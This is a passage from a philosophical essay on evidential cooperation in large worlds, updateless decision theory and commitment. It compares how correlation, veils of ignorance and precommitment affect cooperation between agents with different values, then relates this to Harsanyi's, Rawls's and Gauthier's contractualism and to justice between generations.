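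A large universe changes the result. Suppose that it contains huge numbers of "clippers" in Alice's situation and "staplers" in Bob's, and that each agent's choice shifts its estimate by 20 percentage points for others of its own kind and by 10 for the other kind. As in Treutlein's model, Alice's main cost is now the paperclips that others of her kind give up, and her choice raises the probability of that by only 20 points. If there are n_A clippers and n_B staplers, clippers gain from a deal when

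n_B × c_AB × g_A > n_A × c_AA × l_A,

and staplers gain when the corresponding inequality holds for them. The condition for a deal becomes

(c_AB / c_AA) × (c_BA / c_BB) × (g_A / l_B) × (g_B / l_A) > 1.

With these figures, the product is ½ × ½ × 6 = 1.5, so the two kinds can cooperate. If there are as many clippers as staplers, a stapler must make between two and three paperclips for every paperclip a clipper gives up to make six staples.

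The condition depends on how strongly agents correlate with other kinds *relative* to their own kind. If we assume that this ratio is the same on both sides, we can calculate how much leverage a deal requires:

| Correlation with the other kind, relative to one's own | Required product of the two sides' leverage | Required leverage if both sides have the same |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | More than 1 | More than 1 |
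| One-half | More than 4 | More than 2 |
| One-fifth | More than 25 | More than 5 |
| One-tenth | More than 100 | More than 10 |
| One-hundredth | More than 10,000 | More than 100 |

Knowing one's values could therefore weaken the correlation considerably without removing every reason to cooperate. The remaining partners would be agents whom one can help a great deal while giving up little, or who can do a great deal for one's own values.

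Finnveden thinks the product of the two correlation ratios should be below 1 in all reasonable situations, though he hasn't proved it. One side's ratio could still be above 1. For example, a human who follows EDT might think that few other humans do but that many AI systems will, and so expect to correlate more with the average AI system than with the average human. But the AI systems would also doubt that their choices are evidence about humans, so the other ratio would be correspondingly small.

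The numbers n_A and n_B drop out of the condition for a deal, although they affect its terms. If there were ten clippers for every stapler, each stapler would have to make ten times as many paperclips as before. The condition assumes that everyone agrees on the numbers. As Finnveden notes, agents may disagree if each takes its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. In the example with two possible worlds, agents of each type expected 62.5% of others to share their values and 37.5% not to. If clippers and staplers had those beliefs, each side would think the other was 0.6 times as numerous as itself. The product would fall from 1.5 to 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.54, and no deal would be possible.

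Finnveden's sequel, *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence* (2023), extends the formula to agents who can gather evidence about how strongly they correlate. The clippers and staplers, whose total leverage is 6, can cooperate as long as the correlation ratio on both sides is above about 0.41. If such evidence showed that the ratio was only 0.3, they would have to stop.

Even an agent that passes this test may be left out, like player 3 in Treutlein's example. Finnveden describes a game in which players i and j can each press a button that gives the other $3 but takes $1 from the presser and $1 from a third player, k. If both press, they gain $2 each and k loses $2. Player k can also pay $1 to give i and j $1 each. If all three act, their combined gain is $3, so i and j cannot both get at least $2 unless k loses money.

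Player k would prefer that nobody cooperated. Its best hope may be that, although i and j will press their buttons anyway, its own help is evidence that they will send it something in return. It might then lose only $1.50 instead of $2. Finnveden doubts whether k would be justified in believing this, and doesn't know how to build such reasoning into a general procedure.

### Would correlated agents mostly share one's values?

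This leaves open how strongly agents with different values correlate. DiGiovanni suspects that the correlation is comparatively weak, and doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. In a later comment, he writes that his case basically holds up.

Jim Buhler argues for a similar conclusion in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. He wrote it in 2023 and published it later, saying that it may not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. Buhler accepts that everyone should engage in ECL in theory, but denies that this gives people a reason to change what they do.

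His example is Alice, a young woman who wants to spend her career preventing suffering on a vast scale. He argues that ECL should change her priorities only if three conditions hold:

1. A non-trivial number of her correlated agents have values different from hers.
2. She can find out what those values are and how common they are among her correlated agents, at least well enough to derive some useful rules of cooperation.
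3. She knows of actions that would serve the resulting compromise better than her original plans would.

Buhler mainly disputes the second condition. He argues that two agents who both accept a decision theory that favours cooperation correlate only if they also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence about whether they correlate. He thinks agents usually meet these demanding conditions because they share an origin, such as similar genes or experiences. But a shared origin also shapes values, so agents who correlate with Alice are unlikely to be a representative sample of all cooperators.

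Buhler supports this with an example in which Alice, after lunch, plays one prisoner's dilemma against herself as she was before lunch and another against a randomly chosen cooperator from elsewhere in the universe whose origins have nothing in common with hers. He argues that her choice is surely more likely to correlate with her earlier self's. He adds that when two animals look and behave exactly alike, common ancestry is usually a better explanation than coincidence.

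Some correlated agents may still have values different from Alice's. But they too must have become correlated with her under some narrow set of conditions, so Buhler sees no reason to think that their values are typical. To predict those values, Alice would need extremely accurate simulations, which would probably use more resources than she could gain from compromise. If she guesses instead, she is more likely to give her resources away for nothing than to benefit. He concludes that she should act as if she had never heard of ECL until someone finds a better method.

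The lunch comparison is convincing for two individuals, but it doesn't show how Alice correlates with whole groups. In Finnveden's formula, c_AA is an average over *all* agents who share her values. If concern about suffering arises in many civilizations, most agents who share it are no closer to Alice in origin than most B-agents are. Her near-copies would raise the average a lot only if there were enough of them or if she barely correlated with anyone else. Buhler's argument is therefore stronger for idiosyncratic values, which are more likely to be held mainly by agents very similar to oneself.

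Buhler also argues that correlation is fragile in general. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who presents it, so even two versions of her on different days might fail to correlate. But if moods weaken her correlation with everyone by the same factor, the ratio c_AB / c_AA stays the same. This fragility counts against cooperation only if it weakens her correlation with B-agents more than with other A-agents.

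A calculation in the *Appendix* to Buhler's *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) shows the difference. Alice and Bob each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Buhler shows that Alice should cooperate if she thinks the probability that their decisions correlate is above one-third. This threshold is what Alice gives up by cooperating divided by what Bob gains from it, as in Oesterheld's condition for two similar agents. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, the threshold is between one-third and one-half, depending on how likely Bob is to cooperate if their decisions don't correlate.

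Suppose Alice thinks she has a 10% chance of correlating with any given B-agent and a 20% chance of correlating with any given A-agent. By the one-third test, she shouldn't cooperate if the only other agent is a B-agent. But in a large universe with equally many of both, and with the original payoffs, her values gain an expected 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 per B-agent from her cooperation and lose an expected 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per A-agent, so she should cooperate. The one-third threshold now applies to the ratio of her correlation with B-agents to her correlation with A-agents, which is one-half.

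Defenders of ECL can also overlook the importance of this ratio. Nguyen and Aldred rightly point out that a slight influence on each of a great many agents adds up to a large one. But the losses add up in the same way, since some of those agents share one's values and will be giving something up. One's influence on exact copies also matters when deciding whether to compromise, although Nguyen and Aldred remark that it has no bearing on what to do because the copies already want the same things. An agent correlated only with its copies would expect them all to make the same sacrifice and nobody to help it in return.

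### Committing to help all one's partners

Nguyen and Aldred accept that differences between agents are a real challenge. They mention an unpublished argument that agents' options differ so much that ECL becomes irrelevant. It can even be unclear what counts as not cooperating. Suppose a distant agent can spend its only dollar to give us $10, keep the dollar, or keep it and also give us $1 at no cost to itself. We might regard the free gift as its normal behaviour, while it might see the gift as a concession that deserves something in return.

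Nguyen and Aldred answer that an agent can choose at a more general level, by committing to do its best, from now on, for the aggregate values of the agents it cooperates with. They are optimistic that this commitment would occur naturally to many kinds of agent, that agents can actually make it, and that agents are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it. If all three are true, a clipper's commitment is evidence that staplers commit too, even if clippers and staplers go on to make very different things.

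Many more agents count as partners on this view than on Buhler's. Nguyen and Aldred expect the partners to include some of the naturally evolved civilizations and artificial superintelligences in the universe. They may not include all agents that practise ECL, because agents might fall into several clusters that reason differently, with correlations only inside each cluster. Even then, the agents in one cluster might have values roughly representative of a larger group. Nguyen and Aldred would leave the details to the future, and for now recommend actions that benefit a broad range of values without giving up much of one's own.

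If the set of partners is this wide, it matters less which of them wins a contest for influence. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* concludes that someone who has been promoting one set of values should be somewhat less concerned about promoting it over others, as long as all of them concern the whole universe and are compatible with good reasoning about decisions. Oesterheld's estimate also implies that the gains are large. Nguyen and Aldred report from a conversation that he thinks acting on ECL is about as valuable to him as multiplying the resources of agents with his values by 1.5 to 5.

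A comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* challenges the idea of a general commitment by distinguishing between sincerely intending to help others and making one's future self do it. Suppose a person forms this intention and later faces a concrete choice in which one action is much better for many other value systems than for her own. She may well take that action. But does her choice at that moment give her evidence that others made the general commitment?

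The commenter thinks it probably doesn't. She is now making a particular decision, so she gets evidence only about agents who face a similar one. If she knows she is weighing the matter afresh, and not just following a rule of helping everyone, her choice gives little evidence about who adopted the rule. On this account, she may correlate with many agents when she forms the intention, but with far fewer when she decides whether to act on it.

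She could try to bind herself in cruder ways, such as spending time in communities with different values until she comes to care about them. The commenter worries that she might later find a flaw in the argument for ECL and be unable to change her values back. Also, the more specific her method is, the fewer distant agents will face a similar choice. An idealized agent could commit to changing its values and to restoring them if the argument proved confused, but people can't.

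This objection would apply even if agents with different values can reason alike. If it is right, only agents whose general decisions really control their later ones have Nguyen and Aldred's large set of partners.

### Does a veil of ignorance restore any partners?

The dispute is about how many partners remain for someone who acts on what she now knows. Buhler and DiGiovanni think there are few or no agents whom she could identify and gain by helping. Gloor, and Nguyen and Aldred, would include agents with very different values, as long as those agents face the same general choice of how to cooperate. Finnveden's condition could support either view, depending on the correlations and leverage we assume.

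Going behind a veil can change the correlations. Suppose that the clippers and staplers choose their policy before any of them knows which kind it is. If they all reason in the same way from the same information, they face an identical decision, and the ratio between the two correlations rises from one-half to one. A deal then needs a combined leverage above 1 rather than above 4. For example, if clippers could make only three staples for each paperclip they gave up, they would have a deal with staplers behind the veil but not after learning their values, since ½ × ½ × 3 = 0.75, which is below the required 1.

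The benefit is less certain if agents keep their values in view and ignore only what those values indicate about the world. A clipper still wants paperclips and a stapler still wants staples, so their decisions are mirror images, and whether they correlate depends, as before, on how abstractly the agents reason. Neither kind of veil helps with agents who follow different decision theories or process information in very different ways, because those differences don't come from anything the veil hides.

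Nguyen and Aldred suggest that updatelessness might also restore correlations with agents who know too much about us. A distant superintelligence that has already worked out what we will do learns nothing about our choice from its own. But if it judges its policy by the beliefs it had before working this out, its choice of policy can still be evidence about ours.

This assumes that the agents go behind the veil, but they must decide whether to do so while knowing their own values. Gloor warns that even small asymmetries can then break the correlation. If a Straightforwardist adopts an updateless compromise because she has a good feeling about it, she can't expect Complicatedists to do the same. Going behind the veil makes them her partners again only if she would have done so whichever values she held.

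DiGiovanni rejects the requirement that an agent's choices at different times fit a single plan, which he takes to be the usual reason for being updateless. He writes that he cares intrinsically only about the real world, and sees no independent reason to act as though he also cared about worlds that don't exist. If he is right, the fact that someone would have correlated with B-agents before she learned her values gives her no reason to help them now.

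The timing of a commitment also affects which partners an agent can keep. Finnveden argues that if a follower of EDT modifies itself to keep its present bargains, its later self will try to benefit the agents with whom the earlier self correlated when it made the change. The later self won't start cooperating on the basis of new correlations, but it will keep looking for evidence about who those agents were and change whom it helps accordingly. So an agent that already correlates only with those who share its values gains no partners by committing itself today. To gain partners with other values, it would have to follow a policy that it could have chosen only before it knew what it valued.

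## How far back the veil can be placed, and whether one can still commit

Anyone who thinks about ECL already knows what she values. When she asks which compromise she would have accepted from behind a veil of ignorance, she has a fair idea of whom it will favour. Defenders of the updateless standpoint usually argue that she should keep to its terms because she would once have been glad to commit to them, but she probably never made that commitment. She also passed through many states of ignorance before learning what she now knows, and she might have agreed to different terms in each.

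### What the argument from precommitment proves

Oesterheld argues for being updateless from the position of an agent who has not yet heard the harmful news. In counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for $100 after a coin lands tails, such an agent should commit to paying, even if the coin has already landed, as long as the agent hasn't heard the result. Since an agent may meet many situations like this, it can make one general resolution to respond to all future information as its present self would want, instead of preparing for each situation separately.

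Someone who makes this resolution today binds how she will respond to whatever she learns later. The resolution doesn't hide what she already knows, including her values, so she will still judge every policy by them.

To go further back, she needs another premise. Oesterheld points out that an agent who had always reasoned correctly about decision theory would have made the resolution long ago, and so would pay Omega without having prepared for this particular game. But it doesn't follow that someone who lacked that foresight should pay now. Similarly, a man who would have insured his house last year if he had thought of it doesn't owe last year's premium after the house has survived the year.

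### Insurance sold too late

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, accepts that an agent should turn itself early on into one that pays Omega, because it can expect to profit. But an agent that first thinks about the game when it hears that the coin has landed tails can no longer profit from paying. Armstrong says that this agent got lucky by not committing earlier, and he sees no reason for it to undo its luck.

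Armstrong also replaces the coin with arithmetic. Omega will ask for the money if 17 × 19 = 323, and for a moment you aren't sure whether it does. Armstrong thinks you should obviously do the multiplication rather than use that moment to commit yourself to paying.

This is hard to reconcile with Oesterheld's remark about the coin that has landed unseen. If you really gave even odds to the two answers, a commitment would be worth $4,950 to you in expectation, just as it would be before you looked at the coin. The main difference is how long the ignorance lasts, which is a second in one case and perhaps all day in the other. Either a second of ignorance is enough, or we need to explain which kinds of ignorance count.

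Values are a special case, because an agent can't commit itself before it exists. In Armstrong's example, Omega tells you that you had an even chance of being born with different values, ones you find stupid. Simulations of you and of this other person might have struck a deal before either of you existed, and both simulations would have profited. But you could not have profited from the deal at any point in your actual life. Armstrong describes it as insurance against never existing, which always arrives too late. An agent that turned the deal down would also never have a reason to change its mind.

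Armstrong allows that the deal may still be worth making if a large network of agents enforces it, if you can't tell whether you are one of the simulations, or if the worlds in which you never existed are real and you care what happens in them. He considers the last case acausal trade, because he sees no philosophical difference between other worlds and causally disconnected parts of our own.

The exception for real worlds covers most of ECL. If B-agents live in distant regions of the universe, an A-agent can have a reason to help them even when she knows that she holds A. Armstrong's argument counts against the additional sacrifices that an updateless agent makes, such as helping B-agents who might have existed but don't. His reasoning about the coin also counts against terms that an agent would have accepted only before learning that it would lose by them. When the cake machine makes vanilla,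 agent 1 gets nothing for sending its cake away, and if it never agreed to the original weights, it can expect no profit from honouring them.

### Reasons that need no past commitment

Oesterheld mentions that some people justify updateless behaviour without appealing to precommitment. He doesn't rely on their arguments, which he considers more complicated, less obvious and less well established.

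One such argument relies on uncertainty about who you are. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a perfect simulation of you hearing that the coin landed tails. When you hear this, you may be the simulation. If you give that a 50% chance, and would care about the real person's money even if you were the simulation, then paying is worth $4,950 in expectation by your present beliefs, just as it was before the toss. So you can see that you should pay without returning to an earlier state of mind. But this argument gives little support for a veil over values. Distant agents can correlate with us without simulating us, and an A-agent knows that she holds A, so she can't be a simulation that bargains without knowing its values.

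Others appeal to consistency over time. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, notes that an agent that can turn itself today into something that pays Omega tomorrow should do so under ordinary expected utility theory. The commenter concludes that an agent able to rewrite itself will soon stop updating, and that studying theories such an agent would abandon is a waste of time. More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examined the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time and sketched some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

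Consistency gives an agent who updates a reason to stop updating, but not a reason to disregard what she has already learned. If an A-agent could rewrite herself now, she would design her successor to promote A, using her current estimate of how common A is. Her successor would be perfectly consistent without ever having been behind a veil that hid her values.

### Who receives the gains

In his post, Demski distinguishes two kinds of case in which updateless reasoning seems to help. In an all-upside case, an agent that reasons this way does better in its actual situation. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If it does, it finds the opaque box empty, just like an agent that can't avoid being told what the box contains. If it instead sets the calculation aside and chooses as it would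 have beforehand, it takes one box and finds the million.

In a mixed-upside case, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible versions of the agent, and the paying agent no longer believes those versions exist. Whether the policy is good then depends entirely on the prior probabilities.

We can apply this distinction to cooperation by defining G(s) as how much better an agent does in situation s under an updateless policy than under an updated one. At the post office, every player gets $38 if they all stick to cooperating and $5 if they all respond to the predictions. G is $33 for everybody, so it doesn't matter how likely a player thought she was to be in any particular position.

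In the cake machine example, if agent 1 keeps the original weights instead of resetting them on day two, it gains 2 with strawberry and loses 1.2 with vanilla. Anyone who initially thinks vanilla is more than 62.5% likely will therefore consider the original weights a bad deal, even if they accept every argument for being updateless.

The boundary between all-upside and mixed-upside cases isn't perfectly clean. One commenter objects that the gains go to other possible selves in all-upside cases too. A player who would cooperate even after hearing that everyone else will defect makes it unlikely that she ever hears this, so the gains go to a version of her who hears something else. A respondent accepts this but argues that ruling out bad possibilities is definitely an improvement in all-upside cases, whereas in mixed-upside cases the agent takes a gamble.

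Demski suspects that we may want different mechanisms for all-upside and mixed-upside cases. One could build a decision theory that is updateless only in all-upside cases. A cooperator who adopted it would not let a prediction about distant agents destroy cooperation that benefits both her and them, but she would still refuse to be the first player on the donation ladder, who gives up $2 for nothing. Most of the disputed sacrifices in ECL are mixed-upside, because they require an agent to honour a bet she knows she has lost.

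### Three places to begin

In CLR's post about the pizza, Gloor considers which starting point an updateless cooperator might judge the compromise from. She could go back to the moment when she first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of being updateless. Or she could go back to a "logical prior", meaning the probabilities she would assign before working out even what follows from logic alone. Gloor says that he doesn't understand how logical priors are supposed to work, and that this part of his post is probably confused in places. A veil that hides everything she has observed but leaves her reasoning intact falls between these two starting points.

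These starting points can lead to very different terms. Suppose that all agents hold either A or B, that returns grow with the square root of resources, and that every agent will give the same share x of its resources to the value system it doesn't hold. At first, all agents think that any other agent is equally likely to hold A or B. Then a survey of nearby planets doubles the odds that another agent holds A, and later a theorem about evolution triples them. Our A-agent learned about the benefits of commitment after she read the survey but before anyone proved the theorem.

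If the odds are o to 1 that another agent shares her values, the formula for square-root returns gives her preferred share as

x = 1 / (1 + o²).

For a B-agent, the odds are reversed.

| Starting point | Evidence still in view | Odds that another agent holds A | Share an A-agent prefers | Share a B-agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Survey and theorem | 6 to 1 | 3% | 97% |
| When she first understood commitment | Survey | 2 to 1 | 20% | 80% |
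| Before any observation, with all reasoning kept | Theorem | 3 to 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Logical prior | Neither | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |

Placing the veil further back can mean giving away less. If the A-agent forgets everything she has observed but keeps the theorem, she wants to give the other side a smaller share than she wanted to when she first understood commitment. By the odds she accepts today, she would expect 0.857 units of utility from each other agent if nobody compromised. Giving away 10% raises this only to 0.858, while giving away 20% lowers it to 0.831 and giving away half to 0.707. So whether she does better or worse than with no compromise can depend on the starting point.

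The moment when an agent first understood commitment is the easiest of these to connect with something she could actually have done. But it is arbitrary, because two people with the same values and evidence would owe different shares if one of them happened to read about decision theory a year later than the other, after hearing about the theorem.

The advantage of the logical prior is that, in the example, it is the only starting point from which A-agents and B-agents want the same thing, since neither group yet has any reason to think it is the majority. But I simply assumed that they would begin with even odds of being the majority.

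 Nothing obliges an agent who has not yet worked anything out to divide her confidence equally, and a different division would give different terms.

It is also unclear how much she should forget. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski imagines a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime. An agent that knows no mathematics can't understand the game, and an agent that knows enough can work out the answer and refuse to pay. Agents in between know some rules of thumb about primes, and he sees no natural line between forgetting too little and forgetting too much. An agent that chooses its policy after very little thought may choose a terrible one.

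A commenter tries to draw a line by comparing proof lengths. The agent can search only short proofs, the predictor can search proofs long enough to simulate the agent, and settling the number's status takes an even longer proof. In this model the agent pays. But the agent doesn't know that the answer is out of its reach. As far as it can prove, the answer might be one step away, in which case it couldn't treat the question as an open bet. Demski replies that an agent could guess from experience that a problem is hard. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) describes similar doubts about whether anyone can be updateless in every case, which arose from thinking about muggings that use a digit of a mathematical constant.

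A cooperator who reasons from a logical prior has to set aside enough of her reasoning that she can't work out which value systems the compromise favours, while keeping enough to work out what the compromise requires her to do.

Another question is whose prior to use. One participant in the discussion suggests that the agent should adopt the state of ignorance Omega was in when it chose its question. Another objects that you might then have to pay $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world you always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega thought it likely. The argument from consistency supports using only the agent's own earlier beliefs. If A-agents and B-agents began with different beliefs, the argument gives them different priors, and they need some other reason to adopt a common veil.

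### Expected winners and expected losers

Gloor's main objections to an updateless compromise follow from this. Apart from the extreme option of a logical prior, he finds no true original position, where nobody has any idea which side they are on. Even people who have barely thought about it probably have some idea whether the compromise would help or hurt their values. As with the Straightforwardist who has a good feeling about the compromise, committing because one hopes to win is no evidence that people who expect to lose will also commit.

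The cake machine example shows how much an agent can lose this way. Suppose both agents learn on day one that the machine has a 75% chance of making vanilla, the flavour with which agent 1 loses. Under the original weights, agent 1 expects 0.25 × 4.4 = 1.1 from the compromise, less than the 1.25 it would expect without one, so it won't commit. Agent 2, the likely winner, would expect 3.3 if both committed, compared with 1.75 without a compromise. If agent 2 therefore commits but agent 1 doesn't, agent 2 keeps its own cake when the flavour is vanilla and gives it away when the flavour is strawberry, getting nothing in return. It then expects only 1.5, which is less than if it hadn't committed.

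Choosing the starting point raises the same difficulty. An A-agent in the earlier example who knows about both the survey and the theorem can see that the latest starting point suits her best. B-agents can see that it suits them too, if they get to set the share. Each group will be tempted to find principled reasons for the veil that favours it.

Oesterheld's advice to become updateless before the harmful information arrives survives these objections in a milder case. If the probability of vanilla is 60%, agent 1 suspects that it will lose, but both agents still expect to gain from the original weights. Both can follow the rule "commit if everyone expects to gain by present information" without pretending to have no suspicions. Agent 1 has to drop out only when vanilla becomes considerably more likely, as in the 75% case.

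Even then, the agents can agree on fixed new weights before they learn the flavour. Suppose they think vanilla is 75% likely and agree to double the weight on agent 1's utility whatever the machine makes. If it makes vanilla, they both send their cake, and agent 1 gets 1.2 while agent 2 gets 2.4. If it makes strawberry, agent 1 gets all the cake, which is worth 4.4 to it, and agent 2 gets nothing. Agent 1 now expects 2 instead of 1.25, and agent 2 expects 1.8 instead of 1.75. The agents chose these weights using what they already believe about the flavour, so they are updateless only about what they have yet to learn.

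Gloor's objections are therefore much stronger against going back than against committing from now on. A cooperator who commits today can take today's asymmetries as given and look for terms that all sides still expect to gain from. But she can't recover the gains that she and others could have had by committing before those asymmetries appeared.

Gloor also doubts whether people could keep an updateless bargain after learning that they were on the losing side. Let r be the probability that the loser follows through, and suppose again that the two flavours are equally likely. A winner then expects 2 + 2.4r under the original weights, and a loser expects 1 − r, since it keeps its own cake if it backs out. Before knowing the flavour, each agent expects

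½(2 + 2.4r) + ½(1 − r) = 1.5 + 0.7r.

This exceeds the 1.8 that each would expect from resetting the weights on day two only if r is above about 43%. So the agents can tolerate a lot of backsliding, provided they would reliably keep the less demanding agreement. But an agent that expects to back out has evidence that others like it will too, so it can't treat r as a fact about other people alone.

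Despite his scepticism, Gloor ends by conceding that it might be reasonable to commit now to behaving as if one had committed earlier, in case one later concludes that the earlier commitment would have been rational. This lets a person postpone a question she isn't yet ready to answer. The danger is that she may know by then whether she has won or lost, and will have a motive to decide that the commitment would have been rational if she has won, or foolish if she has lost.

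### Committing before one has thought enough

Oesterheld's advice also has the drawback that the sooner an agent commits, the less it knows about what it is committing to. In a commitment race, agents hurry to bind themselves so that others have to adapt to them. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels at about the same time, they crash.

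*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK, discusses what an agent should do if it commits to a plan and then thinks of a possibility it had never considered. The post is mainly about AI systems that might commit too hastily, but the problem applies to any agent. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now, and follows the policy that is best by that prior.

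In the post's example, Alice plays Chicken against someone who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If she would dare whatever happens, he will foresee this and swerve, so she commits to daring. Then she sees him dare. It occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are "crazy" and dare regardless. To see what is at stake, suppose that winning is worth 1 to her, losing −1 and crashing −10, and let p be the prior probability that she should have given to crazy predictors. Always daring would have been worth

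(1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p,

while a policy of swerving when he dares is worth −1. If p is above about 18%, an open-minded Alice swerves. A closed-minded Alice crashes.

But a normal predictor can exploit this. If he knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, he dares. The post shows that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. It recommends following that policy and accepting the risk.

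Daniel Kokotajlo, who described the problem of commitment races in an earlier post, doubts in the comments that it helps enough for agents to revise their priors whenever they become aware of something new, because others can then race to do things that will make them aware of it. A defender replies that this only gives others an incentive to show an agent possibilities it would have wanted to consider from the start. Causally separated agents can't show each other anything, so in ECL they could race in this way only if they predicted one another in enough detail.

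Open-mindedness matters for cooperation across values because nobody can list all the value systems in a large universe. Suppose an A-agent has committed to sharing her resources equally with B, and later conceives of a third value system, C, which she should have expected to be as common as the other two. If she is closed-minded, she gives C nothing, but if she is open-minded, she gives each system the share she would have agreed to had she thought of C earlier, which is a third under square-root returns. Even then, she ignores later evidence about which of the three is most common. *Open-minded updatelessness* leaves for future work whether agents should also be open-minded about their own values.

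This approach lets an agent correct a hasty commitment, but it needs a rule for setting priors over possibilities the agent has only just thought of. The post discusses several candidates, such as treating all hypotheses as equally likely or favouring simple ones, but doesn't settle on any. Two cooperators who reconstruct their priors by different rules may again end up with different terms.

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) builds on the same idea but applies bargaining within a single agent. It divides the agent's prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. The fallback, if there is no agreement, is what the agent would have done by updating in the ordinary way. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

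Under this rule, an agent need not accept every bet that is good on average. Say agent 1 treats vanilla and strawberry as separate hypotheses, and its fallback is to reset the weights on day two. Keeping the original weights instead would raise its utility from 2.4 to 4.4 if the machine makes strawberry, but lower it from 1.2 to 0 if the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 rejects the deal because it would be worse off under the vanilla hypothesis. If it instead treats the flavour as a fair coin toss within a single hypothesis, it accepts, because its expected utility is 2.2 with the original weights and 1.8 with the reset. How much agent 1 sacrifices therefore depends on how it divides its uncertainty into hypotheses, as well as on how far back it places the veil.

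## The same dispute in contractualist ethics

Moral philosophers argued over veils of ignorance long before anyone applied them to distant agents. Contractualists hold that the principles of justice are those people would agree to under suitable conditions, but they disagree about what people should know about themselves when they agree. John Harsanyi, John Rawls and David Gauthier gave three different answers, and how well a person with no bargaining power fares depends on which answer we accept.

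### Three bargaining positions

In a paper of 1953, Harsanyi imagines someone who ranks whole societies without knowing which of their members she will be. She gives herself an equal chance of being anyone. If a society has n members with utilities u₁ to uₙ, she expects

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

from living in it, which is simply the average. So if she maximizes expected utility, she prefers the society with the highest average utility. Mongin and Pivato note that Harsanyi only sketched this argument, now the Impartial Observer Theorem, in a few lines. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he claims that it needs no additional ethical postulates, because people count equally in the sum as soon as the chooser has an equal chance of being any of them. His theorem of 1955, from which Oesterheld derives the compromise utility function, leaves the weights open.

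Rawls hides more from his parties, who don't know their talents, their place in society or even what they value. They also have no probabilities for who they will turn out to be. He argues that they would then follow the maximin rule and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that this rule leads to absurd decisions. Gustafsson (2018) argues in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that even parties without probabilities would reject Rawls's difference principle, because in some cases they could see that it was against each party's interests.

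Gauthier hides almost nothing from his bargainers, who know who they are and what they can contribute. Each wants as much utility as possible, and morality, for Gauthier, is roughly the joint strategy they would agree on. He adds one restriction, the Lockean proviso, which says that people who want to cooperate may not first improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been with no interaction.

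To compare the three, suppose that Ada and Ben can farm a valley together, while Cal lives there too but can't work. They could choose among three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Ada | Ben | Cal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben ignore Cal | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| They give him some support | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.33 |
| They share equally with him | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks some support because it has the highest average. Rawls's parties pick equal shares, assuming the numbers also measure the goods Rawls cares about. Gauthier's bargainers ignore Cal because he has nothing to offer them. The proviso doesn't protect him, since he is no worse off than if Ada and Ben had never existed.

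Cal is in the same position as player 3 in Treutlein's example. Once players 1 and 2 know who they are, they have reason to leave player 3 out. ECL judged from the updated standpoint is therefore more like Gauthier's bargaining than Harsanyi's or Rawls's. But it can protect some people whom Gauthier's bargainers would abandon, such as the weak civilization that a stronger one may have reason to spare.

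### Justice between generations

Later generations can't repay earlier ones, so they have as little to bargain with as Cal. Help passes from each generation to the next, as on the donation ladder, and the first generation is in No. 1's position. In *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) ask how much each generation should save for its successors if justice is what rational, purely self-interested people would choose behind a veil.

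Contractualists who use a veil of ignorance first have to decide who is behind it. Rawls supposes that the parties all belong to one generation but don't know which. He saw that such parties would have no reason to save. Previous generations have either saved for them or not, the parties can't affect which, and either way they have more for themselves if they save nothing. Rawls at first avoided this result by assuming that people care about their descendants. Mogensen describes this assumption as ad hoc in the seminar talk *The good news about just saving*.

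Rawls later adopted an idea from the philosopher Jane English and required the parties to choose a principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed. But how much people save affects who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. If you are glad to be alive, you may want your ancestors to have saved in exactly the way that led to your birth. It would be absurd to conclude that this pattern of saving must have been just.

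We could instead put everyone who will ever live behind the veil. But who will ever live depends partly on which principles they choose, and they can't coherently choose that some of them never existed. If we add people who might have existed but never will, we give a say to people whom the principles will never govern. They would also have to judge whether existing is better for them than never existing, and it is far from clear that this comparison makes sense.

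Gustafsson and Mogensen think the hardest problem concerns the first generation. Suppose that its members can consume everything and leave no descendants, or save and bring about a second generation that is much richer than they are. We can borrow numbers from a later case in their paper. If the first generation doesn't save, each member has a well-being of 5. If it saves, each member has 1, and each member of an equally large second generation has 13. The parties behind the veil might reason as follows:

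1. Whether the second generation exists depends on which principle we choose.
2. Our own existence can't depend on our choice, since we have to exist in order to choose.
3. So we must be the first generation.
4. We get 5 if we don't save and 1 if we do, so we should choose a principle that requires no saving.

This result trivially passes English's test, because the first generation has no predecessors. The parties have worked out what the veil of ignorance was meant to hide from them, and the second generation will never exist.

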